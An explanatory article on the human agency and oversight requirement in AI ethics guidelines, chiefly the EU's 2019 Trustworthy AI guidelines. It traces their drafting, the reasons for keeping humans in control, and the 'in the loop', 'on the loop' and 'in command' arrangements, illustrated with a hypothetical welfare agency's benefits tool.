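# Human oversight and control requirements in AI ethics guidelines

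## What AI ethics guidelines are and the words they use for human control

AI ethics guidelines are published principles for developing and using artificial intelligence that are not themselves legally binding. Governments, companies, universities, professional societies and campaign groups have issued at least 200 of them, most since 2016. They cover matters such as transparency, fairness, privacy and safety, and they usually call for people to keep control of AI systems. The best known are the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by an independent expert group that the European Commission set up in 2018. Their first requirement is "human agency and oversight".

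Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, uses "guideline" only for documents that prescribe conduct, address the practitioners and decision-makers in AI projects, and deal with the moral side of their work.

Legal scholars class such documents as soft law. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, follows the international lawyer Alan Boyle's account, in which soft law is not binding, consists of general principles rather than rules, and cannot be enforced directly. A company that ignores a guideline's principle of fairness faces no penalty for doing so, although the same conduct may break a discrimination or data protection law. Soft law still influences how officials and legislators see a problem, and its concepts can pass into binding law, as the oversight requirement later did with the EU's AI Act. Koulu treats this as a reason to examine human oversight early,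 because once it defines procedural rights and duties, it becomes much harder to ask whether it works at all.

### Who writes them, and how many there are

In the most cited count, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19, government agencies 18, research institutions nine, and international or supranational organisations eight. Non-profit organisations and professional societies issued seven each, and a federation of trade unions and a political party issued one each. Thirty-four came from the United States or the United Kingdom, while no African or South American country had a document of its own. Twenty-four were written for the issuer's own members or staff.

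Other inventories give very different totals. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) compares several earlier reviews. Two from 2018 cover six and 27 documents, and one from 2020 covers only 22, a year after Jobin and colleagues had found 84. The totals depend heavily on what each reviewer chose to include. Among the broad collections, the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) reached 173 entries. It was run by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, which stopped taking submissions in April 2024 for lack of funds. *Worldwide AI ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), reviewed 200 guidelines and recommendations.

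New guidelines have continued to appear since then. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists India's AI Governance Guidelines, from November 2025, and Korean guidelines for the financial sector, from January 2026. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) lists the British government's 2025 Data and AI Ethics Framework and the 2026 second version of guidance on ethical AI use from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator.

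Few of the earlier guidelines had enforcement mechanisms. Haas and Gießler's *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020), written for AlgorithmWatch, reports that only a fraction of more than 160 guidelines had them. CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies, puts the number at ten in its summary of the same work, *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*.

Human control is plainly a common idea in the guidelines, but the number of documents that require it is hard to establish. Jobin and colleagues sorted the principles they found in 84 documents into eleven groups, led by transparency (73 documents) and justice and fairness (68). Freedom and autonomy came seventh with 34, and that group collects terms such as consent, choice and self-determination. None of the eleven groups has oversight or control among its listed terms, so a rule that somebody must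 be able to stop a system could have been placed under several headings, and the figure of 34 does not measure how many documents require human control. A Harvard study of 36 sets of principles, which the website AI Myths summarises, made "Human Control of Technology" one of its eight themes. Héder, drawing on earlier reviews, also counts human oversight among the leading concerns and relates it to autonomy and accountability.

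### Why they multiplied after 2016

Héder places the guidelines in a long history of attempts to control technology. An American engineering association drew up a code for steam boilers in 1884, after explosions had killed many people, and the code became law in 1907. The code could specify a maximum pressure in pounds per square inch. As technologies became more complex and changed faster, beginning with biotechnology, regulators shifted from specifying the product to giving its developers more abstract instructions. Part of the reason is a problem the writer David Collingridge described in the early 1980s: while a technology is new, nobody knows enough to choose the right rules, and by the time they do, the technology is too established to change easily.

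This history explains why guidelines exist, but not why they appeared when they did. Héder points out that computers were already beating the best human chess players in the 1990s without prompting a wave of ethics documents, and tentatively suggests that the difference is that newer systems are more autonomous and present everywhere in daily life. AI Myths points to scandals. In 2015 Google's photo application labelled a picture of a Black couple as gorillas, and in 2016 Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* described the social damage that algorithms can do. Koulu adds the news outlet ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica reported that COMPAS systematically gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white ones.

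A less flattering explanation is that companies wrote principles to avoid legislation, a practice usually called "ethics washing". AI Myths cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued that corporate money for "ethical AI" served to promote voluntary principles or mild regulation and to prevent outright bans. The site acknowledges that the cause of the boom is hard to establish with certainty, and the dates fit both accounts. But government agencies issued almost as many of the 84 documents as companies did, and human rights groups and trade unions issued some too, so corporate self-interest cannot fully explain the boom.

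*Putting AI Ethics to Work* dates the rush to publish general principles to roughly 2016 to 2019. Computer scientists then worked on fairness and transparency as engineering problems, and attention later moved to audits, impact assessments, standards and regulation.

People use AI so that they do not have to control every detail; an autonomous car that needed an instruction for each turn would be pointless. But they also want to prevent bad outcomes, and, as Héder observes, they cannot list all of those in advance. AI systems now carry out long tasks with little supervision, such as writing and testing software for hours. The more steps a system takes between human checks, the more it matters what "human oversight" requires people to do.

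### The EU expert group

The Commission published a strategy for AI in April 2018 and set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence that June. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the group's coordinator, is the fullest account of its work. The Commission had noticed that many bodies were producing principles at once, which left organisations in the single European market unsure which to follow. It wanted one framework, more practical than the existing ones, and chose 52 experts from 28 countries to write it: academics in ethics, law and computer science, representatives of companies that build or use AI, and members of consumer organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups.

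The group had nine months to write the guidelines and also had to write a second report. It published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments over a six-week consultation. Some comments led to changes. Commenters objected that the draft blurred law and ethics, as though following principles could replace obeying rules, so a small legal task force revised the text to separate the two. The group also added a section on what to do when principles conflict. Under that section, a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable compromise exists. Other disagreements were never resolved. Members argued until the last hour of the last meeting about whether to list artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to learn any intellectual task a human can, among the ethical risks.

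The final text came out on 8 April 2019. It is voluntary and states the group's position, not the Commission's. A notice on the draft had already made the group, abbreviated as AI HLEG, solely responsible for the contents (AI HLEG, 2018). But the Commission welcomed and supported the guidelines in a policy paper the day they came out, which gave them more weight than most soft law has.

One of the 52 members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, immediately attacked the guidelines. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise and not something to be proud of, though he also judged them the best in the world on the subject. According to AI Myths, he complained that industry had dominated the group and weakened the text. Smuha, who was close to the process but also had a stake in its reputation, gives a different account.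 The group adopted the document by consensus, every member signed it although each could have written a dissent, and members often did not divide by interest group on the most disputed points. The 52 signatures do not settle the matter, because a consensus rule stops one camp from imposing its wording but also allows a determined minority to hold out for something softer.

The charge that the guidelines were meant to replace legislation is weaker. In policy recommendations published in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same group urged the EU to consider binding duties, including oversight before use, for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives.

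### From fundamental rights to a checklist

The guidelines call an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and they run from the abstract to the concrete in layers. At the base are fundamental rights, as found in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in international human rights law. From these the group drew four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result. The principles in turn yield seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that presents the document, and Smuha's article describe them along these lines:

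1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and there are proper ways to oversee the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: this covers the quality and integrity of data as well as access to it.
4. Transparency: decisions can be traced and explained, and people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
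5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: this takes in sustainability, social impact, and effects on society and democracy.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The last layer is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for the people who build or use a system. Each layer covers human control. The principle is respect for autonomy, the requirement is human agency and oversight, and the list has questions about what an organisation has done to meet that requirement.

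That list was the least finished part. According to Smuha, the group had hoped to test it on a few real uses before publication but ran out of time. Organisations tested it instead from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and commented through a survey, interviews and an online forum. According to the European Commission, the group presented the revised version in July 2020, the month its mandate ended.

### A welfare agency and the basic terms

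A hypothetical example helps define the terms. A welfare agency has to review 10,000 benefit claims a month. An AI tool recommends whether to pay or stop the benefit for each claim, and caseworkers see the recommendation and can overrule it. Spending ten minutes on every claim would take about 1,670 hours a month, the full-time work of ten or eleven people.

The tool as described provides decision support, meaning that it makes a recommendation and a person decides. If the agency let the tool stop payments without a caseworker, that would be an automated decision. Koulu notes that public and private bodies use algorithms in both ways. Though clear in principle, the difference can be slight in practice, since a caseworker who accepts every recommendation has little effect on the outcome.

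In this example, the provider is the software company that developed the tool and put it on the market. The deployer is the agency, which uses the tool in its work. An overseer is a caseworker assigned to monitor the tool and correct or stop it, and an affected person is a claimant whose benefit depends on the result. The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from later EU law. The 2019 guidelines address "AI practitioners", which includes those who develop, deploy or use AI but not consumers and other end-users.

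Human agency is the ability of people who use an AI system, or are affected by it, to make their own informed choices. A benefits claimant needs it as much as a caseworker does, for instance to understand why a payment stopped and decide whether to appeal. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor the system and can step in, override it or stop it. Control is a broader term for the power to determine what the system does and whether it runs at all. An agency can have formal oversight but very little control if its caseworkers have the authority to overrule the system but no time to read the files.

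The terms "individual right" and "collective good" are used in a dispute over whether the guidelines protect individuals and neglect society. An individual right is a claim that one person can assert on their own behalf, such as a claimant's right to appeal. A collective good is something a society holds in common and cannot divide into individual shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law. If the tool wrongly stops one payment, that claimant can challenge the decision. If it leads the agency to apply the law more harshly in one region than in another, it also harms people who have never claimed a benefit.

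## What the EU guidelines mean by human agency and human oversight

The first of the expert group's seven requirements combines human agency and human oversight, which apply to different people. Agency concerns anyone who uses an AI system or is affected by its results, while oversight is a task that an organisation or public authority assigns to someone. The group listed this requirement first but treated all seven as equally important.

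### From dignity to oversight

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) derives human oversight in four steps, starting from the EU Charter's rights to dignity and liberty. Dignity means every person has a worth that nobody may diminish. The draft adds that people deserve respect as individuals and not merely as sources of data. Liberty means people remain free to make decisions about their own lives.

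The second step is the principle of respect for human autonomy. People who interact with AI systems must keep full control over themselves and be able to take part in democracy, and the systems should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. The third step is to design the division of work between people and machines so that it leaves "meaningful opportunity for human choice". The group writes that this means securing human oversight over the work processes in AI systems.

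That last step is the weakest, because the argument up to then concerns people's choices about their own lives, while oversight gives a choice to somebody at work. In the welfare agency, a caseworker's freedom to overrule the tool is different from the claimant's self-determination. That freedom helps the claimant only if the caseworker uses it on the claimant's behalf, and the guidelines do not explain what would lead the caseworker to do so.

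Under the requirement, oversight is also meant to prevent "other adverse effects", a purpose that can be justified without appealing to autonomy. For example, a tool that miscalculates a benefit payment does harm even if it restricts no one's choices, and a person who corrects the amount is doing ordinary safety work.

Koulu read the guidelines closely alongside two Commission policy papers and found that all three treat the technology itself as the source of danger. They describe AI systems as deceiving and herding people, but hardly mention the developers who build the systems or the organisations that buy them. They are just as abstract about overseers, and do not discuss whether overseers can do the job, when they should intervene or what expertise they need. Koulu concludes that human oversight serves largely to justify automation by putting a human face on it, whether or not the human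 controls anything.

The criticism applies more to the main text of the guidelines than to the whole document. As Koulu also reports, the assessment list at the end includes questions for organisations about who the overseer is, and when and with what tools they can intervene. But the list has no standard for a good answer, so an organisation could name an overseer who has no realistic chance of changing anything.

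### The three parts of the requirement

The requirement has separate passages on fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight.

The passage on fundamental rights calls for an impact assessment wherever a system might harm those rights. According to cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a summary by a German think tank, the assessment comes before development, and the organisation must reduce or justify any negative effects. An assessment this early can still lead to a decision not to build the system. It can also reveal problems that no overseer would notice later. For example, if a benefits tool stopped payments more often for people with irregular incomes, a caseworker who saw one file at a time might never detect the pattern.

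The passage on human agency has four elements:

- People should have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system and interact with it to a satisfactory degree.
- Where possible, they should be able to challenge it.
- The system should not influence them through manipulation or other methods that they cannot easily detect.
- They should not be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, a right that EU data protection law already contained.

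The words "satisfactory" and "where possible" leave the organisation considerable discretion. The passage also refers mainly to "users", which describes the caseworker better than the claimant, who may never see the tool. Yet the right concerning automated decisions makes sense only for the person whose case is being decided. A deployer that took "users" literally could train its staff well without telling claimants anything.

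The EU guidelines describe three forms of human oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The degree of oversight depends on the system's area of application and its risks. Oversight is not limited to the deployer's own staff, since public enforcers must also be able to exercise it within their mandate. Under the guidelines, the right decision may also be not to use an AI system at all.

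### How agency and oversight come apart

Human oversight can be good even when the people affected have almost no agency. For example, an experienced caseworker at the welfare agency might spend ten minutes on each of a tool's recommendations to stop a benefit, and often overturn one. Claimants whose benefits do stop receive only a letter with the date of the last payment. They do not learn that a tool was involved, which facts counted against them or how to appeal.

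Now suppose that the tool decides by itself to stop payments and nobody at the agency monitors it. Each claimant receives a clear explanation, including the income figure that led to the decision, and has 30 days to correct that figure while payments continue. The claimants have a good deal of agency, but there is no oversight. The arrangement might also conflict with the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The guidelines include that right under agency, so agency in their sense involves more than explanations and appeals.

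These two arrangements would catch different mistakes. A claimant knows things that are not in the file, such as the loss of a job last week. But claimants rarely appeal against an overpayment, and those who are ill or read the language poorly may not appeal at all. A caseworker can spot both overpayments and underpayments and protect people who never complain, but knows only what is in the file.

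It still makes sense to put agency and oversight under one heading, because the caseworker both uses the tool and oversees it. A screen that shows a claim in red with the words "high fraud risk" may steer the caseworker's judgment without giving any grounds for suspicion. This would interfere with the caseworker's agency and so weaken the oversight.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

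In its December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence still treated human agency and human oversight as separate requirements. Of the ten requirements, listed in alphabetical order, the fourth was "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" and the sixth was respect for human autonomy and its enhancement. "Autonomy" thus meant the machine's independence in the fourth requirement and the person's in the sixth.

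The group approached human autonomy and the governance of AI differently in the draft's assessment questions. On autonomy, it asked whether users learn that a result comes from an algorithm, and whether they can question that result to find out its purpose and the data behind it. On governance, it asked whether a self-learning system has a stop button, and who in the organisation checks that people keep ultimate responsibility.

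The final requirement kept the main content of both, including the concern about manipulation and the idea that oversight should vary with the system. It added the assessment of fundamental rights, the three named arrangements and the role of public enforcers. But it weakened or dropped several of the draft's more definite commitments.

Under the draft guidelines, good governance meant that users could deviate from a path or decision that the AI system had chosen or recommended, particularly at work. The final text lists the ability to override a decision as one of several things that human command "can include", so what was a permission for the user is now an option for the organisation. The draft's wording also dealt more directly with cases where users have the ability to override a decision but not the permission. For example, a caseworker may have an override button and still be reprimanded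 for using it often.

The draft also gave consumers and users the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to opt out and to withdraw. In the final version, the passage on agency has a narrower protection against solely automated decisions. Part of the opt-out remains under the transparency requirement, where people should be able to choose a human instead of an AI system if their fundamental rights require it. The narrower version is easier to put into practice, because a general right to withdraw could require a welfare agency to run a second, fully manual process for anyone who asked. It also leaves more decisions about AI to the deployer.

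A footnote in the draft included a right for people to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate in their workplace. The final principle says more generally that AI should support people at work and help create meaningful work. The draft also called for a right to "human-centric" appeal or review of AI decisions. The final guidelines kept the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress, but did not specify that a human must hear the case.

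A smaller change was that the final guidelines told systems to prioritise the user's autonomy, rather than the user's well-being "as explicitly defined by the user", as in the draft. The Commission's policy paper of the same day otherwise repeated the passages on oversight almost word for word, but Koulu notes that it emphasised the user's overall well-being. Well-being can conflict with autonomy when the user does not define it. For example, a health application that hides an unhealthy option may improve its users' well-being while taking a choice away from them.

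### Four reasons for wanting a human

Koulu observes that legal scholars widely agree on keeping humans in control of automation, but often say little about why they treat the human element as indispensable. There are at least four possible reasons, and they require different people to be in control.

The most practical reason for human oversight is to catch errors. Suppose the benefits tool gets 200 of its 10,000 monthly claims wrong, or 2%. Caseworkers who correct half of those errors but also overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct recommendations will fix 100 decisions and introduce 98 new errors. Whether that is worth their time is an empirical question, and a second computer program might do the job better. A human reviewer would need to know the benefit rules, have the file and enough time, and be able to act before the payment stops.

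People also want somebody to be answerable when things go wrong. The draft guidelines give the example of a system that misreads a claim for medicine and refuses to reimburse it. Money may put that right, but in a case of discrimination an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much. A program cannot give a meaningful apology, so a person has to. The natural person to give it is a senior official who chose the tool and can withdraw it.

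In practice the blame may fall on the caseworker instead. Koulu cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are blamed when a system they had little control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It is unfair to blame someone who could not have prevented the harm, so answerability depends partly on what the overseer can do. But a minister can answer for a welfare system without personally checking any claims.

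Respect for dignity is a third reason. Hildebrandt, in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that privacy should protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable about individual persons". A person's identity keeps developing through relations with other people and with the surrounding technology, so a profile built from data is always incomplete, however accurate its predictions. Hildebrandt wants the people affected by machine learning to be involved in its design and able to contest its results, but does not call for abandoning it.

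On this view, the claimant needs someone who will listen and has the discretion to consider facts the tool has no field for. That person could be an appeals officer who meets the claimant after the decision and never looks at the tool. The claimant may deserve this hearing even if it rarely changes the result, but a hearing that could never change the result would also be insulting.

The fourth reason, legitimacy, concerns the right of public authorities to make binding decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so structure and limit what people can do, without implying that machines have seized power. He worries that such systems collect people's data secretly, which is a matter of privacy, and that people cannot understand how the systems reach their results, which he considers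 at least as serious.

His argument adapts one by the political philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best:

1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and legitimacy depends on reaching the better ones.
2. Some people know better than others how to reach them.
3. Decisions are therefore more legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority.

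In Danaher's version of the argument, algorithms take the place of the experts. If algorithms predict tax fraud or reoffending better than officials do, the same reasoning favours letting them make the decisions. But he holds that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as outcomes. Torturing witnesses would be unacceptable even if it produced more accurate verdicts, and so would a respectful procedure that led to plainly bad decisions. People should be able to take part in public decisions and understand them, and an algorithm can make both harder even while it improves the results.

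Having an official oversee the algorithm does not solve this problem. If the system relies on factors too complex for anyone to understand, the official cannot easily judge its decisions, and the public still does not know the reasons for them. Danaher thinks that resisting such systems would sacrifice real benefits, and that it is hard to find a satisfactory way to live with them. Legitimacy therefore requires that people outside the agency, such as legislators, judges and citizens, can understand and influence how the system works.

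*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes part of this argument. It accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because opacity leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties towards the public. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so standards made for human rulers apply less strongly to them, and the case against rule by algorithm needs a new basis. This objection is stronger against an imagined state governed by an algorithm than against a welfare agency that uses one, because the agency is a human institution and still has a duty to give reasons when nobody can explain the tool it uses.

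If the benefits tool never made a mistake, no human would be needed to catch errors, but the other three reasons for having one would remain. A tool can apply a harsh rule perfectly, and somebody should still answer for adopting the rule, hear the people it hurts and explain it to the public. Someone who judges legitimacy by outcomes alone would disagree about the last point, because on that view a perfect tool needs no further justification.

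### Less oversight, more testing

The guidelines' main rule for deciding how much oversight is enough is that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. Under this rule, oversight is one safety measure among several, and an organisation with less of one can compensate with more of another.

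The draft had a similar rule based on autonomy instead. The more autonomy a system has, the more testing and governance it needs. The draft described five levels of autonomy, from programs that respond to inputs in fixed ways to machines that have to understand the rules and conventions of their surroundings. The change affects systems that only make recommendations. Suppose the welfare agency has two caseworkers to review all 10,000 claims, which gives them less than two minutes for each. The tool decides nothing by itself, so it has little autonomy, and the draft's rule would require little extra testing.

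Under the final rule, how much extra testing the agency has to do depends on what "can exercise" means. cep paraphrases it as the oversight that is "possible". The agency still has to do little extra testing if an override button is enough to make oversight possible, but a lot if the phrase refers to what two people can do in the time they have. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a button can't prevent harm if nobody has time to use it.

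The rule sets no minimum, so on its own it would permit a well-tested system with almost no human oversight. This is sensible for many systems, such as spam filters, and the guidelines say that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. Other parts of the requirement set limits, however. A tool that stopped benefits without human involvement would still have to respect the right concerning solely automated decisions, public enforcers would need to be able to examine it, and someone at the agency would still have to decide whether to use it.

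The rule does not define how to measure oversight or testing. Oversight could mean hours of staff time, the share of decisions that people review or the share of errors they correct. The guidelines do not specify which, or how much testing makes up for a given loss of oversight. One agency might dismiss half its reviewers after testing the tool on 500 old claims, and another only after testing it on 50,000, and both could say they had followed the rule. The condition "other things being equal" also limits the rule's use, because a system with higher stakes may need both more testing and more oversight.

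Testing and oversight also find different problems. Before launch, testers can look for the failures they have thought of, usually with past data. If Parliament changes the benefit rules in April, a test from January will not show how the tool handles the new ones, but a caseworker may notice within days that it still applies the old income limit.

Even perfect testing could replace only a human's role in catching errors. Stricter governance can fill some of the human's other roles, for example by naming an official who answers for the tool or opening it to outside audit. But neither testing nor governance lets a claimant explain circumstances that the tool did not take into account. That opportunity has to come from the human agency part of the requirement, which the sliding scale does not cover.

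## Human in the loop, on the loop and in command

The EU guidelines define their three forms of human oversight by what people are able to do:

- Human in the loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- Human on the loop: people can intervene during the system's design cycle and can monitor its operation.
- Human in command: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its broader economic, social, legal and ethical impact, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation.

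The guidelines offer the three approaches as examples without ranking them, and an organisation can combine them. In defining human in the loop, the guidelines acknowledge that intervention in every decision cycle is often "neither possible nor desirable". It is impossible where a system acts faster than a person can react, as a car's automatic emergency brake does. It is undesirable where checking every result would take as much work as doing the task by hand, as with a spam filter.

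"Human on the loop" usually refers to a person who watches a running system and can step in, but the guidelines place intervention in the design cycle and mention only monitoring during operation. Read literally, this definition counts an engineer as on the loop even if they set the benefits tool's threshold and leave the software company a month later. It also doesn't require a supervisor who watches the tool in operation to have the power to stop it.

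### The welfare agency under each arrangement

The welfare agency could apply each arrangement to its 10,000 monthly claims. With a human in the loop, the tool recommends a decision and a caseworker makes it. With a human on the loop, in the usual sense, the tool pays or stops benefits by itself while supervisors monitor it. Human in command refers to control by the people who run the agency.

| | In the loop | On the loop | In command |
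|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Ten or eleven caseworkers | Two supervisors | The director and the board |
| When | Before each decision takes effect | While the tool is running | Before the purchase, then every quarter |
| On what information | One claimant's file and the tool's recommendation | Daily totals, alerts and a small sample of files | Reports on costs, errors, appeals and effects on claimants |
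| What they would miss | Patterns across many files | Single errors outside the sample | Faults between reviews, and whatever the reports omit |

Suppose the tool normally stops 400 claims a month, or 20 each working day. In March the tax office changes the format of its data, and the tool starts counting yearly bonuses as monthly income. This adds 15 wrongful stops a day.

Ten caseworkers in the loop would each handle 50 claims a day and see one or two of the bad recommendations. A careful caseworker would notice the bonus and keep the payment going. But each might think the error was isolated, so the fault could last for months. Hurried caseworkers would also approve some of the bad recommendations.

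A supervisor on the loop would see the daily number of stops rise from 20 to 35. If she investigated and halted the tool after three days, 45 households would already have lost a payment. She would probably never notice a fault that affected only ten claims a month, because the totals would barely change.

The director might not hear of the problem until the quarterly review. But only the director could require a retest of the tool whenever the tax office changes its data, bar the tool from stopping any payments, or cancel the contract.

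### Gates and switches

Terms such as "human in the loop" have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons, and people in different fields now use them for very different things. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give two examples of what computer scientists call a human in the loop. In one, a learning system repeatedly queries an annotator for labels on the examples it is least certain about, and it cannot get these labels without the annotator. In the other, a manager could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, but the hiring process may run perfectly well without the manager.

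Baum and Laux therefore propose to classify people by their causal role:

- A human in the loop is constitutive: the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. The person works as a gate.
- A human on the loop is corrective: the process produces a decision by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. The person works as a switch.

A simple test is whether the process continues when the person is absent. A caseworker is in the loop if claims wait for their return, but at most on the loop if the letters go out anyway.

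An older scale of automation levels, which engineers still use, treats the change from human approval to human veto as one more increase in machine authority. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, it carries out the suggestion unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux regard this as a change in kind.

Baum and Laux's classification also departs from the EU definitions. Under the EU guidelines, a caseworker who has 24 hours to object to each of the tool's decisions is in the loop, because they can intervene in every decision cycle. Baum and Laux place the same caseworker on the loop, because a decision takes effect unless the caseworker objects. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff. An approval rule then delays payments, while a veto rule lets decisions take effect unread. Nobody outside the agency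 can tell which decisions were read.

Baum and Laux further divide human on the loop into three modes, by when a person acts. In the synchronous mode, a person can intervene before a particular decision takes effect. The review can take any length of time, so this mode includes a supervisor who reviews a week's decisions on Friday before the agency releases them. In the asynchronous mode, a person looks at logs afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits before the system acts.

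The anticipatory mode partly explains why the EU guidelines put design under "on the loop". Someone who shapes what a system may do can correct it without being part of each decision. But Baum and Laux count design choices as oversight only when the person is setting limits for a particular use of a system in operation and can look at the results and revise those limits, which an engineer who has left the project cannot do.

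### Why approval is not yet oversight

Baum and Laux add that a person counts as an overseer only if they are systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a system consciously and to intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. Their definitions imply that a person acting as an overseer is on the loop, supervising the process from outside, whereas a person whose approval the process needs is part of it.

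They conclude that good human-on-the-loop oversight may protect people better than perfunctory human-in-the-loop oversight. If a caseworker has to approve 300 recommendations a day and clicks "yes" on all of them, a human formally makes every decision to stop a payment but considers none of the claims. A trained supervisor who reads 20 well-chosen files a day and can halt the tool would probably prevent more harm.

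This comparison is between a good switch and a bad gate, so it does not show that switches are better in general. A caseworker who takes ten minutes over each claim and often disagrees with the tool is also a gate, and protects claimants. Baum and Laux can account for this case because they allow one person to hold both roles, so the caseworker can decide the claim and also watch for faults in the tool. To that extent, the dispute is about words. In practice, their argument still means that an agency cannot prove it has oversight by counting approvals.

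Holding both roles creates problems. A caseworker with a daily target has a reason to approve quickly, and a person who uses a tool all day may come to rely on it too much, which is known as automation bias. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level who looks at patterns rather than single cases. They also suggest building the system so that disagreement becomes visible, for example by comparing the caseworker's decisions with an independent benchmark.

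It is also hard to tell from a person's position how independent their judgment is. A judge can form a view from the law and the facts of a case and weigh a defendant's risk score against it. A surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display has no such separate view, because the software supplies part of what the surgeon sees. Baum and Laux describe a less obvious case, in which an intensive care clinician oversees a warning system and can override it. After long use, the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from the system's predictions, so the clinician may miss the same kind of patient that the system overlooks.

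### A doctor, a stop button and an appeals officer

Breast cancer screening illustrates the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. An AI system can mark likely abnormalities on a scan, and a radiologist then studies the image, considers the patient's history and decides on further tests. If the hospital cannot issue a result without the radiologist's signature, the radiologist is in the loop, even if signing has become routine. If the hospital instead releases every "clear" result after 24 hours unless the radiologist objects, the radiologist is on the loop, even though the screen and job title are the same.

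Neither rule guarantees oversight. A radiologist who signs whatever the software marks as clear adds little more than a signature. The head of department might do more for patients by rereading one scan in 50 and comparing the result with both the software's marking and the radiologist's decision. The head would then be overseeing both the software and the person using it. Baum and Laux expressly allow this, as their overseer can intervene against the system, its output, the organisation around it or the human in the loop.

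An emergency stop is the clearest example of a switch. Baum and Laux describe an operator who watches on a dashboard while a fleet of warehouse robots moves goods by itself. The operator can interrupt the robots with a stop button, but the button alone satisfies only the causal half of the definition. If nobody is watching, or nobody knows which alarms are serious, the robots have no overseer despite the switch. A button is also useless against a collision that takes half a second, where a speed limit set in advance would help more. Stopping also has to be safe. Robots can usually stand still, but if a benefits tool halts on payday and the agency has no manual process, thousands of households are left without money.

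An appeals officer is harder to classify. If payments continue until the officer rules, the officer can change a decision before it takes effect, and so is on the loop in the synchronous mode. Usually, however, the payment stops first and the officer restores it weeks later. This case fits the taxonomy badly because the asynchronous mode concerns changes to a system's future behaviour, while the officer corrects a past decision and may leave the tool unchanged.

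The officer also sees only contested claims, and so does not monitor the tool. The officer provides important redress but is not an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense, unless the agency collects the rulings and uses them to correct the tool. Within the appeal itself, the officer is in the loop, because no ruling can be made without one. Whether a person is in or on the loop therefore depends on which process is meant.

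### Why being in command is different

People in or on the loop oversee a system that somebody has already decided to use, while human in command also covers the decision whether to use it. According to the guidelines, human in command can mean not using an AI system in a particular situation, setting levels of human discretion during its use, or ensuring that people can override its decisions.

The wording "in any particular situation" could just about describe a caseworker who ignores the tool for one complicated claim. The rest of the definition does not fit a caseworker, who cannot see the tool's overall economic and social effects and has no authority to act on them. That oversight and authority belong to the agency's management, and above it to a ministry or another public authority.

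Baum and Laux have no separate category for command because they restrict their taxonomy to systems in operation. A director who revises a tool's limits after each quarterly review would count as on the loop. The decision whether to have the tool at all falls outside their taxonomy, since there is no process to oversee until that decision is made.

Command also largely determines whether the other arrangements can work, because management decides how many caseworkers there are, how long they have for each file and how it treats those who often disagree with the tool.

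Some effects of a system are visible only from this level. Suppose the benefits tool becomes very accurate, but stories spread about benefits stopping suddenly, and people who are entitled to help no longer apply. Checking case files would not reveal the problem, because the people who stayed away have no file. Or suppose the agency's experienced caseworkers retire over five years and it replaces none of them. The director still has the formal power to switch the tool off, but nobody is left who could process the claims by hand, so the agency would need years of hiring and training before it could stop using the tool.

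A person in command can still judge badly. The director may have bought the tool to save money and promised the savings to the ministry, which would make it hard to admit that the tool does harm. This is one reason for supervision from outside the organisation, for example by public enforcers.

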